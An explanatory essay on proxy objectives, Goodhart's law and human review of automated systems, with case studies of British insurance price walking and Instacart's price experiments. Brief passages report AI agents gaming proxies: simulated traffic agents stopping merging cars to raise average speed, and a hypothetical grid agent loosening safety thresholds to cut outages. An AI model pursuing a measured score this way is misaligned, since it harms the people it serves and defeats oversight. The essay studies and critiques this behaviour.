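# When automated systems optimise the wrong objective, and whether human review corrects it

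## Proxy objectives, why optimising them goes wrong, and what a reviewer would have to do

Objective misspecification is a mismatch between the quantity an automated system maximises and the goal people want it to serve, where the mismatch changes what the system does. Companies run into it because software needs a number to work towards. A pricing program can maximise this week's margin, but nobody can express "keep customers' trust and stay in business for twenty years" in a form it can compute, so margin is used instead. A measurable quantity used as a substitute in this way is a proxy objective. The broader goal is whatever the proxy stands in for or leaves out, such as fairness, trust, health or the firm's own long-run profit.

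Companies often ask a person to check such systems, and the European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk once those rules apply. The reviewer can try to improve the measured number, for example by catching a price with a misplaced decimal point, or to protect what the number doesn't measure. Success at one of these jobs is not evidence of success at the other, and the two sometimes conflict.

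A proxy is harmless as long as it ranks the available options in the same order as the broader goal, even if its values differ. For example, a shop that cares about profit in euros will still make the right decisions if it maximises profit in dollars. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines misspecification as a proxy's failure to preserve the ordering of what people actually prefer.

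### An old problem

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once the authorities used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts how the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later generalised this into what people now call Goodhart's law: a measure tends to become a worse guide once someone makes it a target. Steven Kerr made a similar point in management research in his 1975 article on the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B, whose examples include universities that hope for good teaching but reward publications. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved in 1991 that people with several tasks shift effort from the ones that are hard to measure to the ones that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this result to AI.

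Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and optimising a proxy sometimes keeps working. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains when, drawing on formal results like those in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). In this account, the proxy score is the true goal plus an error, and the system picks the options with the highest scores. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, the top scorers are mostly good options and further optimisation helps. As extreme errors become more common, they account for more of the top scores, until picking the top scorers gains nothing. In the worst case, stronger selection makes the true outcome worse.

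Ranking a marketplace's sellers by average rating works while good service explains most of the high averages. Once a few sellers buy thousands of fake reviews, those sellers take the top places, and a buyer does better choosing from the middle of the list. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's four-way classification of how optimising a proxy goes wrong, in which fake reviews are an example of the adversarial variant. The other three variants (regressional, extremal and causal) don't require anyone to cheat.

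### Why optimisation drains what the proxy omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models how optimising a proxy goes wrong. In the model, the world has several attributes, and a person always prefers more of each. The attributes draw on shared resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The person can include only some of the attributes in the proxy. The system then changes the world step by step to increase the proxy, which is its only connection to what the person wants.

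If the system settles, every attribute omitted from the proxy will be at its lowest possible level. Suppose one were still above that level. The system could lower it slightly without reducing the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the system could not have settled.

Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy, partly because well-being is hard to measure. Total utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. In the simulation, utility rises, levels off and then falls while the proxy keeps rising. The best attainable total is 20, with five units of each attribute. If no attribute can go below zero,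 a system that maximises only revenue and engagement ends with about seven units of each and none of the other two, a total of roughly 14.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that draining an attribute is not always a disaster, because people may care little about it. Their stronger theorem requires two further conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable, which happens, for instance, when each extra unit of an attribute brings less and less benefit for the resources it uses. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. Under these conditions, for any given level of utility, optimisation is guaranteed to end below that level if the omitted attribute's lowest possible value is low enough. This holds whichever attributes the proxy includes, as long as it omits some, and whichever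 algorithm is used.

The theorem concerns optimisation carried to its limit, and it shows that a better optimiser is not always worth having. Real pricing engines stop well short of that limit, and a company that stops while the true objective is still improving may be better off.

#### What changes when a person can intervene

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The first is to constrain the system to keep every attribute the proxy omits at its present level. If the system can do this, any gain in the proxy is a real gain, but it requires a list of everything that might suffer. The second is to let a person step in at regular intervals, look at the state of the world, and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off.

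Being able to intervene guarantees very little by itself. Between two check-ins, the system might sacrifice a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a listed one, so the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately, which gains nothing. A better guarantee requires assuming that the system is efficient, meaning that it may take resources from omitted attributes but never wastes them. The person then builds the proxy from the attributes they currently care about most, relative to the resources each uses. Near the current state, any increase in this proxy also increases true utility. If the person keeps updating the list before the system moves too far, true utility improves steadily. If the system also holds the unlisted attributes fixed at each step, and the person chooses the list suitably, the process converges on the best state available.

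The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The person must see the whole state of the world, including attributes missing from the proxy, and know how much each attribute matters to them. The system must move slowly compared with the interval between check-ins, and it must not obstruct the update. The person is also assumed to have every reason to intervene, because the utility at stake is their own.

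#### What theory added in 2026

Wang and Huang show that the problem shrinks but does not disappear when a system has partly absorbed the broader goal. Suppose a fraction λ of the system's behaviour responds to the measured score and the rest to what people value. A quality that people value at w but no one measures then carries a weight of only (1 − λ)w, while a measured quality also gains weight from its reward. For example, if λ is one half, two qualities both deserve a weight of 1, and the measured one is rewarded at 1, the measured quality gets its full weight and the unmeasured one gets half. The system spends too little effort on the unmeasured quality whenever λ is above zero, though the effect is weaker if work on the measured quality also improves the unmeasured one.

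They also argue that the gap grows as systems acquire tools, because evaluators would have to check how the tools interact. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, but evaluation budgets seldom grow that fast.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study much more capable agents with a fixed objective that scores outcomes. Under their conditions, an objective that stays safe would have to contain a prohibitive amount of information about human preferences. In one of their examples, an agent that runs software for an electricity grid is assigned to reduce outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. The main theorem makes the severe assumption that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, though a variant relaxes this somewhat. They also prove that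 a suitable proxy containing little information can still improve on the starting point if something limits how hard the agent optimises, a result they call Goldilocks' law. They favour continually updating the objective but leave open when that would work, so the hopeful part of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result still depends on its original assumptions.

### Three ways to choose the wrong proxy

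Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort bad proxies into three kinds.

- **Misweighting.** The proxy contains the right things in the wrong proportions. A retailer's objective might count both margin and repeat custom, but give repeat custom so little weight that the system trades it away.
- **Wrong ontology.** The proxy uses a different concept to capture the one that matters. A call centre wants solved problems and measures short calls, so a caller whose problem is hard gets a quick goodbye.
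- **Wrong scope.** The proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. A delivery firm that tracks punctuality only in cities will tend to let rural parcels wait.

They then trained agents on nine deliberately flawed proxies in four simulations: road traffic, pandemic policy, an Atari game and insulin dosing. Performance on the true goal suffered in five of the nine cases but not in the other four. More capable agents often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true goal.

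In one traffic task, the aim was short commutes and the proxy was high average speed. Agents with small neural networks let cars merge onto the motorway, which slowed the others a little. Agents with larger networks stopped the merging cars on the ramp, which raised the average speed but left those drivers stuck. The switch came suddenly as the networks grew, and Pan and colleagues saw such jumps in four of the nine tasks. In most cases, the proxy and the true goal had been strongly correlated. A manager who checks that a metric has tracked the real goal in the past therefore learns less than they might think about what will happen when a stronger optimiser pursues that metric.

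### A shop with two prices

In an invented example, a shop sells an item that costs it 6. Each week, 100 shoppers would pay up to 13 for it and another 100 would pay up to 10. At a single price of 10, the shop sells 200 items at a margin of 4 and makes a profit of 800. At 13, it loses the second group and makes 700, so a program that must choose one price picks 10.

When the program can tell the groups apart, it charges the first group 13 and the second 10. This raises weekly profit, the measure it optimises, to 1,100. In this example, the first group then finds out, and half of it leaves for good after week one.

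| Policy | Week 1 | Each later week | 52 weeks | Price gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price of 10 | 800 | 800 | 41,600 | 0 |
| Prices of 13 and 10, nobody leaves | 1,100 | 1,100 | 57,200 | 3 |
| Prices of 13 and 10, half the first group leaves | 1,100 | 750 | 39,350 | 3 |

With the departures, the firm ends the year 2,250 behind where a single price would have left it. This is a gap between the proxy and the firm's own long-run profit. Pan and colleagues would call it an error of scope, because the program counted one week when the owners cared about many. The firm is 300 ahead after the first week and loses 50 of that lead each week afterwards, so the two pricing schemes are level at the end of week seven. Anyone who evaluated the new prices after a month would have called them a success. Whether separate prices earn more over the year depends on how many of the 100 customers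 leave, which the shop probably does not know in advance. They still earn more if 43 leave, but not if 44 do.

Fairness is another matter. Take it to mean that two people pay the same for the same thing. That is gone from the first hour of the first week, and it stays gone if every shopper comes back. In week one the same 200 people buy the same 200 items as they would have at a single price, so the extra 300 is simply money that the first group would otherwise have kept. (Pan and colleagues would probably file the omission under wrong ontology, the label they give to a pandemic proxy that ignores political cost.)

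Separate prices are not always a plain transfer like this. If the first group would pay up to 20, the best single price would be 20, and the second group would not buy. Charging the second group 10 would then let them buy without making anyone else worse off. People can reasonably dispute whether the price gap is unjust in such a case, and they cannot settle the question by looking at profit.

The two gaps need different fixes. Telling the program to maximise profit over 52 weeks, with a decent forecast of departures, closes the first. It doesn't reliably make the prices fair, because if the forecast is that ten shoppers will leave, the program will still charge 13. Requiring the program to charge both groups the same brings the price back to 10 in every case. But if nobody would have left, that requirement costs the firm 15,600 a year, and somebody has to decide that equal treatment is worth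 it.

### Checking decisions and checking the objective

In output review, a person checks the system's individual decisions before or after they take effect. An override occurs when the reviewer replaces a decision with a different one. In objective review, people examine and change what the system optimises, or the constraints on it.

The output reviewer in the shop would see a screen showing a shopper, a price of 13, a prediction that the shopper will accept and a margin of 7. The next screen might show a price of 10 and a margin of 4. Neither screen looks wrong on its own. The unfairness shows only when the two are compared, and the commercial damage would come in later weeks. A determined reviewer could change every 13 to a 10, but they would be applying a different objective by hand, one shopper at a time, while the program kept proposing 13.

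The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a similar view of reviewing single decisions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns against using human reviewers to justify deploying defective systems, because such systems often produce subtle errors that even trained people miss. The theory does not support relying on this kind of review either. The person in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model changes the proxy or turns the system off but never corrects individual actions, so the model's favourable results apply only to review of the objective.

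The most tempting mistake in reviewing an objective is to judge changes to a system by the proxy itself. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a check which approves only updates that raise the measured score can approve a series of updates that each lower the true score. For example, a program might solve ten tasks, all too slowly to count towards its measured score. An update that makes one task fast and breaks another raises the measured score from 0 to 1, but lowers the true score, the number of tasks the program can solve, from 10 to 9. After five such updates, both scores are 5.

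A reviewer also needs something to adjust. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) compares building preferences into a system's training with training it only to predict and applying preferences afterwards. Suppose a bank's model estimates the probability that a payment is fraudulent. If blocking an honest payment costs 1 and missing a fraud costs 9, the bank should block payments at a probability of 10% or more. If the bank later decides that blocking honest customers is three times as bad as it had thought, it can raise the threshold to 25% visibly and without retraining the model. If it had weighted the errors during training, the model might no longer distinguish the cases that the new threshold needs to separate. Building preferences into training can still be better when people cannot make good use of raw probabilities, because the limits of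 human attention then do more harm than the lost flexibility.

Some owners may be unable to adjust an AI agent's reward rule. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models a firm that decides how much of its capacity to hand to an agent but has to take the agent's reward rule as given.

### What a reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) name four conditions for effective oversight: the power to make a difference, enough knowledge of the situation, control over one's own actions and attention, and intentions that fit the role. For misspecified objectives, it helps to split the knowledge condition in two, because a reviewer can have all the facts and still not recognise them as harm. It also helps to treat self-control as part of having the time and freedom to act. The reviewer then needs to see the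 harm, recognise it as harm, have the time and power to act, and have a reason to act. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model assumes that the person meets all four conditions, but a company has to arrange for its reviewers to meet them.

Harm can be hard for reviewers to see because the proxy affects what appears on their screens. In the shop, a customer who leaves generates no transaction to review. Recognising harm also depends on what reviewers believe their job is. A reviewer whose task is to protect margin will look at prices of 13 and 10 side by side and conclude that the program is working.

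Reviewers who formally have the time and power to correct a system often lack them in practice. Between 2014 and 2019 Poland's employment services used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but according to the EDPS they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. In 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to alter how the regulator applied the algorithm.

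Of the conditions for effective review, a reviewer's reason to act is the one organisations most easily destroy without noticing. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax records against welfare claims and sent out debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices and could in theory stop them. But management set targets for the number of notices, which gave staff a proxy objective of their own, and many passed notices through without a proper check.

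Sterz and colleagues note that having to file a report after each override can also deter people from overriding when they should. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a 2020 result by Athey and colleagues that workers have less incentive to gather information when an AI makes most of the decisions, so a firm may do better to leave authority with people even where the AI predicts more accurately. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) treats motivation as something the design of the reviewer's job can strengthen.

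Reviewers are also prone to two opposite psychological errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. It is worse with good systems, because it is rational to pay attention to other things when the system is nearly always right. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and even experienced radiologists were affected. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's output even when it is better than one's own judgement.

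Whether a decision shows automation bias or algorithm aversion depends on the standard used to judge it, and the choice of standard matters when the system's objective is misspecified. Suppose the reviewer in the shop changes a price of 13 to 10 for a shopper who would have paid 13. Judged by margin, the override loses 3 and looks like algorithm aversion. Judged by fairness, the override is correct, and the colleague who approved every 13 shows automation bias. The rate at which reviewers agree with a system is therefore not very informative by itself. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That could be because the tool was very good or because officers had stopped checking.

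## Insurance renewals in Britain: charging loyal customers more

Many British home and motor insurers used to attract new customers with a discount and then raise the price at each renewal for those who seemed unlikely to leave, a practice known as price walking. Insurers could identify these customers from their renewal history, because policies usually last a year and people who have renewed several times without shopping around will probably do so again. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how insurers treat their customers, began a market study of price walking in 2018 and banned it from January 2022. In 2025 the FCA's economists compared prices before and after the ban.

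### How an insurer optimises a renewal price

A premium covers the claims the insurer expects to pay, the expense of selling and running the policy, and a margin. The insurer can charge different margins to two drivers who pose the same risk. *General insurance pricing practices* (2019), the interim report of the FCA's market study, found that only one firm in its sample applied the same margin to all its business. Most firms used retention models, which estimate how likely customers are to renew at each possible price. Firms' pricing models used from under 50 to over 400 factors. Some factors, such as having a smoke detector, are clearly related to risk, while the customer's web browser and the time of day they buy are less obviously related but may help predict who will accept a price increase.

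In the simplest version of the calculation, m is the margin in pounds and p(m) is the chance that the customer stays at that margin. The insurer chooses m to maximise m × p(m). If the chance of staying falls in a straight line, so that p(m) = a − bm, the best margin is a/2b. Take two customers who each have an expected cost of £300, including expenses:

| | Chance of staying | Best margin | Renewal price | Chance of staying at that price | Expected margin |
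|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer A | 0.95 − 0.0025m | £190 | £490 | 47.5% | £90.25 |
| Customer B | 0.95 − 0.01m | £47.50 | £347.50 | 47.5% | £22.56 |

An extra £10 lowers the chance that A stays by 2.5 percentage points and the chance that B stays by 10 percentage points. This is the only difference between them, and it makes A's insurance £142.50 more expensive. The best margin, a/2b, does not include the expected cost of £300, so it depends entirely on how the customer reacts to price.

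Real insurers don't let half their customers go each year, because they would lose the margins on those customers' later renewals. Most firms in the FCA's sample therefore used models of a customer's lifetime value. If a customer is worth a further V in later years, the insurer maximises (m + V) × p(m), and the best margin falls by half of V. Suppose a newcomer who is comparing quotes reacts to price as B does, and the insurer expects to earn £100 from them at later renewals. The insurer then does best by selling the first year's policy at a loss of £2.50.

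The FCA's *Pricing practices in the retail general insurance sector* (2018), a review of 18 home insurance firms, found that they often priced new policies as much as 30% below cost. The firms generally aimed to break even after two or three years by raising premiums sharply in the second and third years.

Unlike the program in the shop, which counted a single week, insurers were already counting years, and price walking was what their calculations recommended.

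### Who paid, and how much

The FCA's *General insurance pricing practices* (2020), the final report of the market study, gives average prices for a typical risk:

| Product | New customer | Customer of more than five years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | £285 | £370 | £85 |
| Buildings | £130 | £238 | £108 |
| Buildings and contents | £165 | £287 | £122 |
| Contents only | £56 | £138 | £82 |

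People who had stayed for five years or more held about 10 million policies. The FCA also counted everyone whose premium was at least 50% above the market average for their risk, however long they had been with their insurer. In 2018 that was 6 million policyholders, who would have saved £1.2 billion in total by paying the average. They included one in five customers with combined home cover and more than one in three with contents-only cover, but only 8% of motor customers. The £1.2 billion covers only one year, and some of these people had received a discount earlier. Loyalty did not explain all the high premiums, since nearly half of the motor customers paying them had been with their insurer for less than four years.

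The clearest common trait among high payers was knowing less about how renewal pricing works. Older people paid more, mainly because they stay with an insurer longer. For combined home insurance, people with incomes below £30,000 paid higher margins than those with higher incomes.

The evidence that high payers were especially vulnerable is weaker than the early publicity suggested. In 2019 the FCA reported that one in three high payers in its consumer research showed at least one sign of vulnerability. A year later it reported that none of its four drivers of vulnerability, such as poor health or low financial resilience, was consistently more common among high payers. Some poorer customers probably gained from price walking. The likely winners in the FCA's 2018 review included unemployed renters and people with low credit scores, who tend to switch insurers and get the discounts for new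 customers.

The FCA found no evidence of excessive profits, and motor insurers in its sample earned only about £2 per policy on the core product. Much of what loyal customers overpaid went on discounts for new customers and on the cost of attracting them, which came to about £2 billion a year for insurers alone. It was hard for any one insurer to stop overcharging loyal customers, because it would have had less money for discounts, and rivals that kept price walking could have undercut it on comparison websites.

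### What the firms' own reviewers could see

Insurers had people reviewing their prices. The FCA's staff held more than 100 meetings and interviews at the 18 firms in the 2018 review, and found that the insurers' reviewers mostly considered the proxy. Firms generally had a process for escalating important pricing decisions to more senior staff, but they judged importance by measures such as profit or premium income, and not normally by the effect on customers. Three firms had no written pricing strategy and took their aims entirely from the business plan. In some firms, the documents used for pricing decisions listed customer impact as a factor, but the staff who prepared them didn't know it was listed.

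Senior managers were poorly placed to notice the harm. Their information packs often contained graphs and tables with little or no commentary, and many firms had no suitable data to identify the customers who paid unusually high margins. Some firms had already decided to reduce the highest margins but could not always tell the FCA how many customers this would affect or by how much. When the FCA asked who would be accountable for a pricing error, staff often named more than one person. All the firms had a policy on vulnerable customers, but they used it mainly in their call centres and not when setting prices.

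The call centre was also where a person could override a renewal price. At some firms, a customer who rang to object could get a discount. The system generated the offer based partly on the customer's lifetime value, so the override served the same objective as the original price. The discounts helped only customers who rang, and none of the renewal documents that the FCA examined in 2019 mentioned that customers could negotiate.

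Some firms went further and reviewed the objective. By 2019 most limited renewal prices, for example by capping the margin from any one customer, and some switched off optimisation for customers above a certain age. Firms usually phased in price reductions over several renewals. At least two had tested or launched products with more transparent renewal pricing, one of which promised renewing customers a price at least as competitive as an equivalent new customer would get.

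The regulator first tried to improve firms' internal review. In October 2018 it wrote to chief executives, telling them to act immediately on any of the failings that applied to their firms and to make clear who was responsible for pricing decisions and their effects on customers (FCA, 2018). A year later it found that some firms had improved but that the quality of oversight still varied widely. From 2019 to 2021, insurers across the home and motor markets continued to earn higher margins on customers who had stayed longer. The firms' own caps may have prevented some of the worst prices, but they had not ended price walking.

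### The 2022 rule

Since 1 January 2022, the price an insurer offers for renewing a home or motor policy may not exceed the equivalent new business price. This is what the firm would charge the same person for the same policy, through the same sales channel, if they were a new customer. For products no longer on sale, the firm has to use a close match. The FCA's *General insurance pricing practices* amendments gave firms until 17 January to finish the changes, provided they repaid anyone who lost out through the delay. Firms must also report pricing data, and a senior manager has to confirm each year that the firm complies. (In June 2025 the FCA began consulting on scrapping the form used for this confirmation.)

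The rule adds a constraint that links two prices the optimiser used to choose separately. It doesn't define a fair margin or give insurers a new objective. Suppose, ignoring later years, that loyal customers react to price as A does and newcomers with the same details react as B does. The insurer has to quote both groups the same price.

If there are three newcomers for every loyal customer, the most profitable shared margin is about £58. Loyal customers then pay £358 instead of £490, and newcomers pay about £11 more than before. But if there is only one newcomer for every loyal customer, the insurer makes more by charging everyone £490 and losing the newcomers. The insurer's best choice changes at two newcomers for every loyal customer. The rule therefore protects loyal customers only if the insurer values new business enough. The FCA expected that insurers would, because a firm that raised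 its new-customer prices would lose market share.

Insurers may still charge different margins to different people. If a model predicts from someone's details that they care little about price, the firm can quote them more from the first day, but it can't charge them more for having stayed.

The rule also makes output review more useful, because a renewal price of £490 beside a new-customer price of £358 is plainly a breach.

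### What happened to prices

*An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) was written by FCA economists, so the regulator was evaluating its own policy, though an outside academic reviewed the work. It used data on the policies of about 10% of customers at 16 home insurance firms and 13 motor insurance firms from January 2019 to March 2024. These firms had about 80% of the home market and 57% of the motor market. According to the FCA's *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies Technical Annex* (2025), the sample left out groups of fewer than 1,000 policies, which may have excluded some of the old, closed products that firms had supervised least.

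| Average price | New customers, before | New customers, after | Existing customers, before | Existing customers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | £176.64 | £222.36 | £272.02 | £271.53 |
| Motor | £458.24 | £569.38 | £437.48 | £460.19 |

In home insurance, the price gap between new and existing customers roughly halved, from £95.38 to £49.17. Almost all of the change came from new customers paying £46 more, while the average existing customer paid 49p less. These figures are not adjusted for inflation. The expected cost of claims on a home policy rose by about half between the two periods, so existing customers got a better deal than the 49p fall suggests.

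The motor figures move the other way, which Chan and colleagues also count as a success. Long-standing motor customers tend to be safer drivers, so they should pay less than newcomers. They paid only £20.76 less on average before the rule, and £109.19 less afterwards. The insurer's expected margin is a more direct test because it allows for risk. In both markets, the margin still rises the longer a customer stays, but much less steeply than before.

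These before-and-after comparisons don't prove that the rule caused the change, because the years they cover included the pandemic, high inflation and, from July 2023, a wider duty on financial firms to deliver good outcomes for customers. Still, the rule directly targeted this pattern, which several years of caps, committees and warnings had not ended. One likely reason for the difference is that the rule applied to every insurer at once, so a firm no longer risked losing new customers to a price-walking rival by treating its loyal customers better.

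#### Did insurance get cheaper overall?

It is harder to tell whether average prices fell, because the rule applied to every insurer. Chan and colleagues grouped policies by underwriter, intermediary, sales channel and type of cover, then measured how steeply each group's pre-2022 margins rose with customers' length of stay. The rule required the biggest pricing changes in groups where margins rose steeply. Before the rule, average prices in those groups had moved in parallel with prices in groups where margins rose little or not at all, so the rule was the probable cause of any later divergence.

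Using this method, the researchers estimated that the rule lowered motor premiums by £6.63 per policy, with a plausible range of £0.68 to £12.59. The central estimate is just over 1% of the average premium. Across about 28 million policies, it comes to £185 million a year, or £1.6 billion over ten years, compared with the £2.5 billion the FCA had forecast for motor insurance. They found no statistically significant effect for home insurance, where the FCA had forecast savings of £1.7 billion. They suggest that weaker competition may be one reason, since the ten largest insurers had about 80% of the home market but only 65% of the motor market. The effect may also have been too small for the method to detect.

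The motor estimate also calls for caution because it relies on the flat groups as a guide to what would have happened anyway. Once rivals had cut their discounts, firms that had never price walked could perhaps charge newcomers more too. If they did, part of the £6.63 reflects a rise in the flat groups rather than a fall in the steep ones.

#### Costs and remaining breaches

Small firms initially spent an average of £5.0 million complying with the whole package of reforms, which also made it easier to cancel automatic renewal. This was more than twice the FCA's forecast of £2.2 million. Large firms spent £6.3 million, less than the £9.4 million forecast. Running costs were higher than forecast for both, at £0.8 million a year for small firms and £1.2 million for large ones. Only nine home insurers and six motor insurers supplied figures, and those with high costs may have been more willing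 to respond.

Breaches still occur, mostly because of technical errors, such as a system failing to carry a change in a customer's details into the new price. Chan and colleagues describe these errors as common but not unreasonably frequent. Firms compensated the customers affected. A few firms had misunderstood the rules, but the FCA's supervisors found no evidence of deliberate avoidance in the breaches they identified.

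Where margins still rose the longer customers stayed, firms could usually give a reason the rules allow. For instance, people who choose a more expensive policy for its brand are also more likely to renew, so they make up a growing share of long-standing customers. Internal reviewers can deal with a misplaced customer record quite well, but they have no reason to object to the higher margin on brand-loyal customers, because it is legal and profitable.

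### Lost discounts, thinner cover and ways round the rule

Many respondents to the FCA's proposals warned that insurers would charge new customers more to make up for lower renewal prices. Some added that people would stop shopping around, which would weaken competition and eventually raise prices for everyone. The FCA accepted that some regular switchers would pay more. It replied that the discounted prices were unsustainably low, that insurers used them to attract many customers whose prices they would later raise, and that competition for new customers would limit any rise. When it announced the final rules, the FCA again said that the cheapest deals would probably disappear.

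That answer works well for someone who takes a discount and then stays for ten years. It works less well for someone who switched every year and did pay less, and most people in the FCA's survey thought it fair that those who shop around save money. Chan and colleagues could not establish who had gained or lost, because their data described policies and not people's circumstances. Those who gained may include vulnerable people who struggled to shop around, or wealthy people who never bothered, and those who lost may include poorer households that relied on the discounts.

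Critics also feared that insurers would recover the money by quietly removing cover from their policies. Chan and colleagues checked seven common features in each market, such as legal services and windscreen cover, and found no significant change in how often policies included them. Average claims payouts were stable. Cover limits on home policies rose for most customers, but so did the compulsory excess (the part of a claim the customer has to pay) on motor policies. Chan and colleagues concluded that the evidence on quality was mixed.

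The sample may also have missed part of the change. The comparison website Go.Compare reported that the number of "essentials" car policies, which are cheaper and cover less, almost tripled after January 2022. A quarter of the sampled firms sold no such policies up to 2024, and two others had introduced them before the rule. Households short of money may simply have wanted cheaper cover.

Firms can also use basic policies to get round the rule. In what Chan and colleagues call tiered pricing, a firm renames its existing policy "Gold" and launches a cheaper "Bronze" version for newcomers. In brand cycling, a firm attracts customers to one brand with low prices, later raises that brand's prices for everyone, and moves its discounts to another brand. In the earlier example, the insurer could charge £490 under the old brand, where few newcomers would buy, and £347.50 under the new one. Within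 each brand, renewing customers would pay no more than new ones, but A would again pay £142.50 more than B.

The FCA's rules forbid arrangements that defeat the purpose of the price limit. But a firm can also have good reasons to launch a cheaper brand, so supervisors can no longer rely only on comparing renewal prices with new-customer prices and have to judge each case separately. Chan and colleagues don't estimate how common either practice is.

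## Grocery prices on Instacart: tests that customers discovered

Instacart, a large American online grocery marketplace, used to help grocers study how shoppers react to prices by showing different people different prices for the same item. Two customers looking at the same carton of eggs, from the same store at the same moment, could see prices 80 cents apart. In December 2025 three non-profits published an investigation of these tests, and Instacart ended them within two weeks. The tests caused an outcry even though Instacart says it assigned prices at random, unlike the British insurers, which raised prices for people who seemed unlikely to leave.

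### How the tests worked

In 2022 Instacart paid $59 million for Eversight, a company whose software runs price experiments, according to SiliconANGLE's *Instacart shuts down dynamic AI pricing experiments following scrutiny of its tests* (2025). Groundwork Collaborative's report of the investigation, *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025), quotes Instacart's promise to grocers of 1% to 3% more sales and a 2% to 5% increase in the profit from each additional sale.

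Instacart describes the tests as short and random. The software sorted customers into groups by product category and store location, then showed some a price slightly above the old one and others a price slightly below it. Because the software assigned these prices at random, a grocer could attribute a clear difference in purchases to the price, and then change the price for everyone.

In an invented example, a box of cereal costs the grocer $3, and the software shows it to two groups of shoppers:

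| Price shown | Shoppers | Buyers | Revenue | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | 1,000 | 200 | $800 | $200 |
| $4.50 | 1,000 | 150 | $675 | $225 |

A grocer should charge $4.00 to maximise revenue or $4.50 to maximise margin. The experiment is equally sound for either objective, so someone has to choose between them.

The table does not show how shoppers would react to learning about the test. The method excludes that reaction by design, because it works properly only when shoppers assume the price they see is the normal one. Instacart told grocers in its marketing that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment" and called the price changes negligible.

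Even after customers found out about the test, its results would not show their reaction. Suppose one in ten shoppers then leaves Instacart, regardless of the price they saw. The number of buyers falls to 180 at the lower price and 135 at $4.50, and the margins fall to $180 and $202.50, so $4.50 still looks 12.5% better. Because the test only compares the two groups, it cannot detect a loss that affects both equally. The advertised gains were also small. A 1% to 3% rise in sales disappears if the customers who leave account for about the same share of sales.

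Eric Anderson and Duncan Simester measured a related reaction in *Price Stickiness and Customer Antagonism* (2010), using a 28-month randomised experiment with more than 50,000 customers of a retailer. People who had bought a product and later saw the same retailer selling it for less made fewer purchases afterwards, and the retailer's most valuable customers reacted most strongly. These customers were comparing prices over time, not with what other shoppers paid, so the result doesn't show how many people Instacart stood to lose. It does show that a price difference can reduce a retailer's later sales, an effect that a short test doesn't measure.

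### What the volunteers saw

In September 2025, the consumer group Consumer Reports, the think tank Groundwork Collaborative and the journalism organisation More Perfect Union ran five tests of Instacart prices, three for Safeway stores and two for Target stores. In each test, volunteers met on a video call, or in one case in a conference room, and all added the same 18 to 20 items to their Instacart carts at the same time. They took screenshots of the prices and stopped before paying. To keep delivery costs out of the comparison, they chose pickup or entered the store's own address.

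Although 437 people sent in prices, the researchers analysed only 193 submissions. Many of the others lacked some screenshots or showed the wrong product or store. That is a lot of data to lose, but there is no obvious reason people who missed a screenshot would have seen different prices.

About 74% of the items appeared at more than one price, and some appeared at five. For items with more than one price, the gap between the lowest and highest averaged 13% and reached 23%. At a Safeway in Seattle, 8% of shoppers saw a box of crackers at $3.99, while 62% saw it at $4.89. The gap for a whole basket averaged about 7%. The Seattle basket cost between $114.34 and $123.93, and one at a Target in Saint Paul cost between $81.24 and $86.78.

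Most shoppers fell into groups whose members saw identical prices for every item. The Saint Paul store had seven such groups. People in an expensive group usually paid more for most items, so high and low prices did not fully cancel out within a basket.

Sometimes only the apparent discount varied. Every volunteer at one Washington Safeway could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. In a smaller check in November, 88 volunteers looked up two products at 15 retailers and found similar price differences at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts.

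#### The figure of $1,200 a year

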